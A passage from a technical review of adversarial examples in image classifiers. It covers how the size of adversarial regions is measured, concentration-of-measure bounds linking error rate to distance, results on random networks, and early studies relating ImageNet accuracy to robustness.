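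Coarse rounding probably did not cause the failure. The measurements were fine enough to distinguish valid inputs (0.0017) from natural errors (0.0009) and Carlini-Wagner examples (0.0003). If FGSM examples on the main CIFAR-10 network had been as far below valid inputs as they were on MNIST, their mean would have been about 0.0005, and the difference would have been visible.

### Independent evidence on accuracy

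Zhao and colleagues got a similar result with a different measure, CLEVER, on the first 100 test images of each dataset. On an MNIST network with 99.1% accuracy, the mean score for valid inputs was about 33 times the mean for FGSM examples. On a CIFAR-10 network with 80.3% accuracy, the ratio was only 1.4, and the error ranges of the two means overlapped. For Carlini-Wagner examples on the same CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was 770. Looseness in ERAN can't explain the small ratio for FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, because CLEVER doesn't use ERAN's proofs.

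Zhao and colleagues also blame low accuracy, but for a different reason. They argue that most attacks on valid inputs succeed easily on a poor network, so valid inputs look like FGSM examples. They therefore attribute the problem to small radii around valid inputs rather than to large holes. This fits the 2020 figures better, since the overlap there arose mainly because the radii of valid inputs fell.

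Overshoot could again explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST scores are too large to be L-infinity distances on the usual pixel scale, so they are presumably L2 distances. The FGSM step of 0.3 used here on MNIST has an L2 length of at most 8.4, about 2.4 times the mean score of a valid input. The step of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 has an L2 length of at most 2.8, about 7 times the mean score there.

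The best evidence for the accuracy explanation comes from a second CIFAR-10 network in the same study. Zhao and colleagues compared the two networks using measures of how hard each input was to attack, which take less computation than finding its radius. One measure was the number of iterations that a repeated, small-step version of FGSM needed to change the label. It gave an AUROC of 0.71 on the network with 80.3% accuracy and 0.90 on the network with 90.5% accuracy. Both tests used CIFAR-10 images and FGSM examples made at a step of 0.05, so neither the image collection nor the step can explain the improvement.

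The two networks differed in more than accuracy. The first was a 12-layer convolutional network and the second was GoogLeNet, a larger design, and they ran on different software. The results for Carlini-Wagner examples moved the other way, with the AUROC falling from 0.998 on the less accurate network to 0.918 on the more accurate one. The attack's settings also differed between the two runs and may explain this drop, but if so, they had a large effect of their own.

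The study also shows that a network can mislabel more than a fifth of ordinary images and still leave FGSM examples easy to detect. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98 for FGSM examples on a network with 77.36% accuracy. That network is less accurate than the CIFAR-10 network on which the method struggled. The comparison is imperfect, because the same accuracy is harder to reach with 1,000 classes than with ten, and the FGSM step was different (0.016 under the L2 norm).

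FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 can also differ from valid inputs in ways that the radius doesn't measure. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, made small random changes to images and counted how often the label changed. On their CIFAR-10 network, it changed about 24% of the time for valid inputs and more than 60% of the time for FGSM examples. The radius depends only on the nearest point with another label, whereas this test samples many points around the image. Two images with the same radius can have very different proportions of nearby points with another label.

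Wang, Dong and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 network, which had 90.5% accuracy, but altered the network instead of the image. At the smallest alteration, labels changed for an average of 2% of valid inputs, 14% of FGSM examples and 20% of Carlini-Wagner examples. This order is consistent with overshoot, because FGSM examples should lie further from the boundary. On MNIST the order of the two attacks was reversed. Labels changed for 48% of FGSM examples and 12% of Carlini-Wagner examples, so the test can't be detecting only distance from the boundary.

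### What remains of the accuracy explanation

Accuracy may still matter indirectly. If inaccurate networks tend to have smaller radii around valid inputs, a fixed step will overshoot further on them, so both the attack and the network will contribute to the failure. The three CIFAR-10 networks from 2020 show no such tendency, but they are too few and too similar to rule it out.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. On the main CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step of 0.01 would be about 6 times the valid mean, the same relative size as a step of 0.1 on the main MNIST network. If this step raised the ratio from 1 to about 3, step size would explain most of the failure, since accuracy would not have changed. If the ratio stayed near 1, the cause would have to be the network or how its radii were measured. Repeating the test on copies of one network trained to different accuracies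 would show whether accuracy also contributes.

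## How is the size of an adversarial region measured?

The "holes" explanation requires big adversarial regions, but researchers measure their size in several ways. One measure is the distance from a valid input to the nearest error, which is the input's robustness radius. Another is the share of a ball around the input (all points within a chosen distance) that the network mislabels. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call this share the adversarial density. A third measure is the region's width, which is how far the wrong label extends around an adversarial example. This distance is the adversarial example's own robustness radius.

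In the two-pixel picture, the distance from x to the pocket is 0.08. The pocket fills 4% of a ball of radius 0.2 around x and is 0.04 wide at the centre. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, use volume instead of the share of the ball. Their "adversarial volume" is the volume of the mislabelled part of the ball, excluding points that a person would also relabel.

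### A flat boundary and a thin wedge

In 784 dimensions, one of these measures can be large while another is tiny. Take a valid input x the size of an MNIST image and the L2 ball of radius 2 around it.

Suppose that one classifier has a flat boundary at distance 1 from x and mislabels everything beyond it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that a flat boundary at distance ε cuts off at most

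½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

of a ball of radius δ in n dimensions. Here that is less than 10⁻⁴⁹. A random change of length 2 spreads over 784 directions, so it typically moves the image only about 0.07 towards the boundary or away from it.

A second classifier mislabels only a thin wedge, shaped like a slice of cake with an angle of 3.6 degrees at its sharp edge. The edge is 0.001 from x, and the wedge widens away from x. Whether a point is in the wedge depends on only two of the 784 directions. A random change almost always moves the image much further than 0.001 in those two directions, so the chance of landing in the wedge depends almost entirely on its angle. The wedge covers 3.6 of the 360 degrees, so that chance is about 1%.

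| | Flat boundary | Thin wedge |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from x to the nearest error | 1 | 0.001 |
| Mislabelled share of the ball | less than 10⁻⁴⁹ | about 1% |
| Greatest width at any error in the ball | 1 | 0.06 |

Here the classifier whose errors are farther away mislabels the smaller share. The opposite can also happen. Baluta and colleagues draw two classifiers, and the one whose nearest error is farther away mislabels more of the ball.

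The share of the ball that a hole fills is an especially poor guide to the hole's width. A spherical hole of radius 1 can contain an adversarial example as robust as x is under the first classifier, yet the hole would fill only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the ball, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Stalder and colleagues compare a sphere with a thin filament of equal volume. Random noise easily moves an adversarial example out of the filament but often leaves it inside the sphere.

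The "holes" explanation is a claim about width, because it requires FGSM examples to have radii as large as those of valid inputs. This is possible with the flat boundary, where an error at distance 2 can have a radius of 1, the same as x. The test fails on the wedge for a different reason. The radius of x is only 0.001, so any threshold that rejects the widest part of the wedge also rejects x. The CIFAR-10 overlap looks more like the wedge, because it arose mainly from small radii around valid inputs.

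How easy it is to find an adversarial example depends on how the attacker searches. Share matters for a random search, which would need about 100 tries to hit the wedge and would never hit the region behind the flat boundary. Distance matters more for an attack that uses the network's gradients. Sutton and colleagues prove that in a simple model with a flat boundary, the gradient points along the shortest route across the boundary. A fixed-size attack is less likely to overshoot a region if the region is wide.

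### Adding noise to adversarial images

If adversarial images were isolated points, a little noise would restore their correct labels. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested this on two MNIST classifiers and on OverFeat, a large convolutional network for ImageNet. They made 125 adversarial images for each classifier, using an attack that searches for the smallest distortion that produces a chosen wrong label. They then added random noise to every pixel of each adversarial image and its original, 100 times at each noise level, and recorded the new labels. The noise had between 1/32 and 32 times the variance of the adversarial distortion.

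The adversarial images were fairly stable. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original distortion to remove the wrong label from all of them, especially on ImageNet. Tabacof and Valle concluded that many adversarial images lie in large, "relatively dense" regions, though the original images were even more stable. Individual adversarial images varied a lot around the averages, with some losing the wrong label under weak noise and others keeping it throughout.

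This is not evidence of large robustness radii, because random noise rarely tests the worst direction. An adversarial example 0.1 beyond a flat boundary in 784 dimensions has a robustness radius of only 0.1, but random noise of length 1 would return it to the correct side fewer than 3 times in 1,000. It would look very stable in the noise test and could still fail a radius test.

The regions may also not be enclosed pockets. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) paired ordinary images with adversarial images that an ImageNet network had wrongly put in the same class. For each of 1,000 pairs, they found a path between the two images along which every point they sampled kept the label. An adversarial example can therefore belong to the same connected region as ordinary images of the wrong class. On two CIFAR-10 networks, they also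 found that the boundary near ordinary images was almost flat in most directions. Neither result gives the width of the region around an adversarial example, because a narrow passage can join two large areas.

### Random search from a valid input

Starting from valid inputs gives a very different impression. Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs into pairs of classes, and trained a small convolutional network on each pair. For each image on which a gradient-based attack succeeded, they recorded the length of the smallest successful perturbation. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long, and counted the images for which at least one caused an error. They also tested two existing ImageNet networks at 10 times the length.

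The table gives their results on test images, with medians for the paired classes. The last three columns are percentages of the images on which the attack succeeded.

| Images and network | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Random, 2 times | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
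| Traffic sign pairs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

2,000 random perturbations, each twice as long as a successful attack, almost always fail to change the label. If all 2,000 fail for an image, the mislabelled share of the ball around it is probably below about 0.15%. This is consistent with Tabacof and Valle's results, because they started from adversarial examples. A nearly flat boundary would produce both results, since noise would rarely push a valid input across it and would often fail to push an adversarial example back.

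A flat boundary can't explain the CIFAR-10 results in the table, however. At the recorded distance, it would cut off at most one ten-millionth of a ball 10 times as large. Random search would then find an error for at most about 1 image in 5,000, but it found one for 41% of them. Either the boundaries curve around the images or the attack missed closer errors. A modest miss would be enough, because if the nearest error were half as far away as the attack suggested, that limit would rise from one ten-millionth of the ball to about 1%.

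### Estimating the mislabelled share

The obvious way to estimate the share is to test random points in the ball and count the errors. This fails when errors are rare, as a share of 10⁻¹² would take about a trillion samples to produce a single error. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, break the problem into steps that are each easy to measure. They score every point by how far the highest score for a wrong label exceeds the score for the correct one, so a point is an error once this difference reaches zero. The method then works as follows:

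1. Draw 10,000 random points from the ball and find the score that only the top tenth of them reach.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 points again.
3. Move each copy by many small random steps, refusing any step that leaves the ball or takes the score below the cut-off.
4. Repeat with a new cut-off until it reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

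If six rounds each keep a tenth of the points and 30% of the next set are errors, the estimated share of errors is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. Without any errors, the process would never end, so it stops and returns zero when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

Webb and colleagues first checked the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties of this network, 172 could fail. The method found a failure for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion points took about 3 minutes per property and missed eight of the failures. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with two layers of 256 units, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever errors were common enough for both to work. A smaller ball was enough to reach a given share of errors on CIFAR-10, which fits the smaller radii that Liu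 and colleagues found around valid inputs there.

Whether training reduces the share of errors in a ball depends on the ball's size. Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and measured this share as training went on. The share fell in balls of radius 0.2, but in balls of radius 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. They also caution that, against a real attacker, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are.

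Sometimes it is enough to know that the share is below a limit. The program that Baluta and colleagues built in 2020 samples points until it can decide with 99% confidence whether this is so, and it works on ImageNet networks far too large for complete verification. For each image, they used it to find the largest ball in which errors make up less than about 1 in 1,000 points, and compared the ball's size with the smallest perturbation that an attack needed. Across 38 networks, with 25 images for each, the average correlation was 0.86 for an attack that repeats small gradient steps and 0.84 for Carlini-Wagner. For Carlini-Wagner, the correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.99 between networks. On a given network, the images that are easy to attack as measured by distance are therefore often the same as those measured by share. The correlations do not show whether different networks would be ranked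 in the same order by the two measures.

### Counting errors exactly

A complete verifier can compute the exact share of inputs that produce errors on a very small network. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use the verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any errors and whether it contains any correct outputs. If it contains both, they cut the box in half and check each half the same way. Eventually every piece is either all errors or all correct, and adding up the sizes of the error pieces gives the share.

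The number of pieces grows very quickly. On networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units, exact counting took three to four hours. With five or ten inputs, it didn't finish in 24 hours.

Their faster method samples some errors, splits the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly, then scales the count back up. Running the whole procedure 350 times gives a lower limit that is correct with at least 99% probability, and applying it to the correct outputs gives an upper limit. For a network with ten inputs, the method took five hours to place the share between 74.3% and 77.2%. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, the range was 2.4% to 5.2%. An interval about 3 percentage points wide is useful for shares like these, but it would be too wide for image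 classifiers, where the share can be far below one in a million.

### Size and accuracy

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, measured the mislabelled share on four MNIST networks with different accuracies. To make counting feasible, they reduced each image to 100 black or white pixels and restricted each network weight to +1 or −1. For each of 30 test images, they estimated how many of the possible ways to flip a few pixels would change the label. Each estimate had an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

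| Accuracy | Up to 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | Unfinished counts at 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 0 of 30 |
| 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 0 of 30 |
| 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 4 of 30 |
| 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% | 17 of 30 |

Only at changes of 5 pixels does the least accurate network have the fewest adversarial inputs and the most accurate the most, as the paper concludes. More than half of the most accurate network's counts at that size ran out of time. Smaller changes show no trend, and the networks with 79% and 80% accuracy have the largest and smallest shares of adversarial inputs. The four networks also differ in their numbers of layers and units.

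Baluta and colleagues also retrained each network, which allows a comparison with the design held fixed. They used two training methods, both with FGSM examples, and saved two versions from each. All four new versions of the 76% network were more accurate, at 82% to 84%, but their average number of errors within 2 pixels rose from 561 to between 615 and 960. Two versions of the largest network had almost the same accuracy, 88.2% and 88.3%, but averaged 607 and 890 errors. Higher accuracy did not reliably come with a smaller share of errors within 2 pixels, although training on adversarial examples may itself have affected the counts.

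Distance can also differ between networks with similar accuracy. In *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022) trained two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in how many images each training step used. Their test accuracies were similar, but one network labelled more images correctly under each attack in the study.

The noise test gives a rough comparison of width. Tabacof and Valle applied it to two MNIST classifiers, a logistic regression that mislabelled about 7.5% of test images and a convolutional network that mislabelled 0.8%. They scaled the noise to the distortion in each adversarial image, so the test indicates a region's width relative to its distance from the valid input. Weak noise returned more of the logistic regression's adversarial images to their correct labels, which is the opposite of what the "holes" explanation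 predicts. Under the strongest noise, however, more of the logistic regression's images kept a wrong label.

Tabacof and Valle suggest that the shallow classifier is the more robust of the two, but the distortions needed to fool it were not clearly larger. Their standard deviation averaged 18 out of 255 brightness levels, compared with 23 for the convolutional network, and both figures varied widely between images. The comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy on width because it covers only two classifiers with very different designs. The certified radii of Liu and colleagues' FGSM examples measure width more directly, but they can't isolate that effect either.

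## What does a classifier's error rate imply about the distance to its errors?

A mathematical argument can isolate the effect of accuracy, which the measurements on trained networks could not. If inputs follow a simple enough distribution, a classifier's error rate alone limits how far a typical input can be from the nearest error. An error here is any point that the classifier labels wrongly, whether or not an attacker chose it. Distances below are L2 unless otherwise stated.

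### Most points are close to any set that is not tiny

The easiest distribution to work with is the standard Gaussian, in which each coordinate is drawn independently from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 784 coordinates, as in an MNIST image, a typical point is at distance √784 = 28 from the origin, but any single coordinate is still below 2 about 97.7% of the time.

A point's distance to the half of the space where the first coordinate is negative depends only on its first coordinate, so 97.7% of all points are either in that half or within 2 of it. In one dimension, 2 is a large distance, because a typical point is only about 1 from the centre. In 784 dimensions, almost every point is either in that half or can be moved into it by a change of at most 7% of the point's distance from the centre.

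Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It holds for any set that contains half of the probability, whatever its shape, and in a weaker form for smaller sets. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) describes the same effect on a sphere, where almost every point is a short jump from any set that is not too small.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes this exact. If errors have probability m under a standard Gaussian, then

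P(a random point is within t of an error) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + t)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a single standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The two sides are equal when the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. No other shape with the same probability keeps a larger share of points more than t away.

Suppose m is 26.34%, the error rate of Liu and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network. Φ⁻¹(0.2634) is −0.63, so at t = 0.63 the right-hand side is Φ(0), or one half. At least half of all points are therefore within 0.63 of an error. For the 1.38% error rate of their main MNIST network, the distance is 2.20. Both distances apply to an imaginary Gaussian problem with the same error rates, not to the networks themselves.

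About a quarter of the points in the first case are errors already, at distance zero, so the limit for valid inputs alone is a little higher. Applying the inequality to the correctly labelled points also limits how deep inside the error set an error can be. At least half of the points in each group are within the distance shown:

| Accuracy | From any point to an error | From a valid input to an error | From an error to a correctly labelled point |
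|---|---|---|---|
| 73.66% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 98.62% | 2.20 | 2.22 | 0.26 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 3.09 | 0.20 |
| 99.9999% | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0.14 |

Higher accuracy raises the upper limit on the typical distance to an error, but slowly. To double that limit from 2.20, the error rate would have to fall from 1.38% to about 5 in a million.

The last column gives the "holes" explanation some support. If the boundary is flat, these limits are exact, and the median error is almost twice as far from the boundary at 73.66% accuracy as at 98.62%. At the lower accuracy, the median valid input is only twice as far from the boundary as the median error, compared with 8.5 times as far at the higher accuracy. These figures describe errors that turn up by chance, but an attacker can look for the rare errors that lie farther from the boundary.

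High accuracy does not guarantee any minimum distance to an error. Suppose a classifier's errors fill thin parallel slices, each 0.0001 thick and 0.1 apart. The classifier is 99.9% accurate, yet every point is within 0.05 of an error, far below the ceiling of 3.09. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a method for turning an accurate classifier into a robust one, but the guarantee applies to the new classifier rather than the original.

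The ceiling is less informative for L-infinity distances, which Liu and colleagues used. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the inequality to these distances and finds the same ceiling for a standard Gaussian. A classifier reaches this ceiling if its errors depend on a single coordinate. If a flat boundary gives all 784 coordinates equal weight, small changes to each add up, and the L-infinity distance is 28 times smaller. At 98.62% accuracy, the distance would be 0.08 instead of 2.20.

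### Networks trained on two spheres

A ceiling matters more if trained networks come close to it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, tests whether they do on an artificial problem. The network has to decide which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. The paper proves that if a classifier mislabels a share m of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(m)/√n in n dimensions. For m = 1% and n = 500, this ceiling is 0.10.

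Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks in 500 dimensions, with four runs for each combination of three designs and five training set sizes. They recorded the error rate and the distance to the nearest error at several points during training. The distances were close to the ceiling throughout. An eight-layer network with 29 million weights followed nearly the same curve as a much simpler one with a single hidden layer.

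In a separate experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random points. An attack that searched only along the inner sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 from its random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The short distance to errors is less surprising given the inequality, since an error rate of 1 in 10 million would limit the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.23.

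Adversarial examples are avoidable on this problem. With unlimited training data, the simple network learned a perfect boundary and had none. With a million training points, its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion, but it still had adversarial examples.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, for this dataset, only reducing the error rate can make adversarial examples much rarer. They also conclude that nothing distinguishes an adversarial example from any other error, since a small change to the input would correct almost any error. That is a problem for a detector that looks for signs of tampering, but a radius test doesn't depend on such signs.

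### Errors in random noise

Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, but random noise added to a photograph can. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to apply the inequality to real image classifiers. They took an image, added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and measured the share μ of noisy copies that the network mislabelled. If the boundary near the image is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

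d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If noise with σ = 0.1 produces an error rate of μ = 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away from the original, which is more than 20 times as far.

Ford and colleagues compared the flat-boundary prediction with the behavior of trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the error rate reached 1%, then searched for the nearest error with an attack that repeats small gradient steps. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to the nearest error was close to the prediction for most images. The network that deviated most was trained on adversarial examples, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

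The prediction can still be badly wrong for a single image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, which implied an error at a distance of 0.246. The attack found an error with that label at 0.189. With any wrong label allowed, it found one at 0.024, about ten times closer than predicted. The small CIFAR-10 networks that Sutton and colleagues tested also had boundaries that were far from flat.

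For any classifier, even one whose boundary is not flat, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distances measured on the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to this limit, so there was little room to increase them except by reducing the error rate in noise. Training on adversarial examples increased the distances on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing this error rate.

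These results link distance to accuracy on noisy images, which can differ greatly from accuracy on clean ones. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images labelled 77.5% of test images correctly at σ = 0.15, while the ordinary network scored 95% on clean images. Clean accuracy therefore does not determine the μ in the formula. The link between distance and noisy accuracy does not always hold either. On MNIST, adversarial training made a network more robust to small perturbations without reducing its errors in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

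### From Gaussian points to photographs

Another way to extend the inequality to images is to assume that a smooth function produces them from Gaussian points. Image generators work this way. They take a random vector z and turn it into an image g(z). Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that moving z by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much. If no label covers more than half of the images, then

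P(the label changes within η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L, this is at least 83%. If z has d coordinates and the generator g preserves length on average, a typical image has length about √d, so 2L is small by comparison when g is smooth and d is large.

This formula limits the distance to any change of label, so it does not include the error rate and applies even to a classifier with no errors. If people really do resist all small perturbations, then no smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can describe natural images, as the paper also concludes.

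Fawzi and colleagues tested how close trained networks come to the limit, using a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. The bound implies that a change of at most 10% of an image's length is enough to change the label of at least a quarter of images. For a network with a 5.5% error rate, a change of only 0.023% was enough for a quarter of images, more than 400 times less. For an adversarially trained network, the figure was 0.20%, even though its error rate was 16.0%. Part of the gap may come from a pessimistic estimate of the generator's smoothness. When the researchers avoided that estimate by measuring changes to z instead of to the image, the networks were within a factor of about 4 to 6 of the limit.

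Some bounds make no assumption about how images arise, but they cover all possible images, most of which look like static. Dai and Gifford (2021) prove one in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, for any label that covers at most half of all possible images. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, their theorem implies that fewer than 2.3% of the images with that label would keep it under every change to 44 or fewer of the 784 pixels. The theorem also applies to a person who sorts images by hand. It doesn't show how many recognisable images are vulnerable to such changes.

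A bound from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* shows how much depends on where the images lie. Pixels run from 0 to 1, and U is the highest density that a class reaches, where 1 means that its images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values. If the classifier gives the class's label to less than half of the space, the share of the class that it either mislabels or would relabel within distance t is at least

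1 − U · exp(−πt²) / (2πt)

For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and the share at t = 1 is at least 99.3%. A class of real photographs fills only a tiny part of the space. If it filled 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space, U would be at least 10¹⁰⁰, and the bound would give no information at distances below about 8.5.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, checked this assumption by shrinking high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes. As the resolution rose, each class filled an exponentially smaller part of the space, contrary to what most of the theory assumes. Adversarial examples still became easier to make, on both ordinary networks and networks designed to be robust. The researchers leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' design is responsible. They also cite a proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only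 if at least one class is confined in this way, though such confinement does not guarantee that one exists.

The Gaussian ceiling assumes that points vary equally in every direction. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors can be much further away than the ceiling allows. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space along one of the directions in which the digits vary most. It contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away on average. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. They also found a half-space in a direction of little variation that contained 0.01% of the images but was only 0.084 away on average. On real data, a smaller error set can therefore be much closer to typical images than a larger one.

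Other researchers searched for the best possible error set on real images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method for this and usually found a large gap between the limit set by concentration and the best robust networks of the time. Prescott and colleagues widened the gap by searching among half-spaces. For L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they raised the estimated limit from about 82% of images to above 93%, so an imperfect classifier could in principle label more than 93% of images correctly under every such change. They conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on the datasets they studied, but they do not show how to train such a classifier.

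The 93% limit may be too high, because a real classifier's error set may not resemble a half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) requires the error set to contain images whose correct label is uncertain, as the error sets of real networks tend to. This requirement lowered the estimated limit in every setting tested. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive a separate limit of 67.49% on CIFAR-10 from the overlap between classes, but it applies to provable robustness.

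Classifiers can also make many errors in regions where test images never occur, and accuracy does not count these errors. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial image problem with a known true boundary between classes. With nearly unlimited training data, natural errors were mostly close to that boundary, while adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to images that the problem could generate reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%, so most of them were in parts of the space that a test set does not sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably can't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

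### Untrained networks

If low accuracy brings errors closer, the effect should be clearest in an untrained network. Several theorems cover networks with random weights that assign one of two labels by the sign of a single output. They concern the distance to a change of label rather than to an error, because a random network's labels are unrelated to the true ones.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first of these results for L2 distance. They assume a fully connected ReLU network of fixed depth, with Gaussian weights and each layer much narrower than the one before. For any input x with d coordinates, most such networks give a different label to some point within about ‖x‖/√d of x, up to logarithmic factors. Following the gradient in small steps is enough to find such a point. The result holds for any distribution of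 inputs, so the cause here is the network rather than the geometry of the data.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the requirement that layers shrink, but only for two-layer networks. Their ReLU networks must be somewhat wider than the input, though not exponentially wide. If the input has length √d, three things are true with high probability:

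- the output is about 1 or smaller
- the gradient has length about 1
- the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d

The network therefore behaves almost like a linear function near the input, and one step of length about 1 along the gradient changes the sign of its output. For an MNIST-sized input of length 28, this step is a few per cent of the input's length, although the proof allows for a larger constant.

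*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends this to any fixed depth, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth. Some limit on depth is necessary because very deep random ReLU networks can have almost the same output everywhere, so that no nearby input gets a different label. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other activation functions and drops the restrictions on width.

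*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives a simpler proof that also covers convolutional networks. Its constants are explicit for activation functions such as tanh. With 784 inputs and a fully connected first layer, at least half of random networks change their label within a distance of 6.7 from an input of length 28. Covering 95% of networks requires a distance of about 11. For a convolutional first layer, d is the number of values at each position rather than in the whole image. A colour photograph has only three values at each position, too few for the bound to be useful.

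These results fit both accounts of the CIFAR-10 failure. Zhao and colleagues blamed small radii around valid inputs, and a random network has small radii around almost every input. The network is also nearly linear, so the region beyond the boundary is wide, as the "holes" explanation requires. An attacker can defeat a radius test by moving an input twice its distance to the boundary, as with any flat boundary.

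Bartlett and colleagues say it is an open question whether trained networks stay this close to linear. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, after scaling each image to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, they found an adversarial example within a few units. This is roughly the scale that the theory gives for random weights, so training had not moved the boundary much farther from the images.

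## Do more accurate networks have larger robustness radii?

A lower error rate raises the theoretical upper limit on the typical distance to an error, but a network's actual radii can be anywhere below that limit. Only measurements can show whether more accurate networks have larger radii. If they do, low accuracy could explain the small radii that Liu and colleagues found around valid inputs on their CIFAR-10 networks. Distances below are L-infinity unless stated.

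### Two early studies of ImageNet networks

Two early studies attacked well-known ImageNet networks and reached opposite conclusions. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, tested eight networks with accuracies between 56.8% and 74.9%. The more accurate networks generally needed larger changes before they mislabelled an image. For one photograph of a tiger shark, an L2 change of 15.8 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255) was enough to make VGG-16 mislabel it, while ResNet-152 needed a change of 165.9.

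Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 networks with accuracies between 41.5% and 82.7%, and concluded that the more accurate networks were easier to attack. They summarised the trend in a formula:

smallest change found ≈ 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate)

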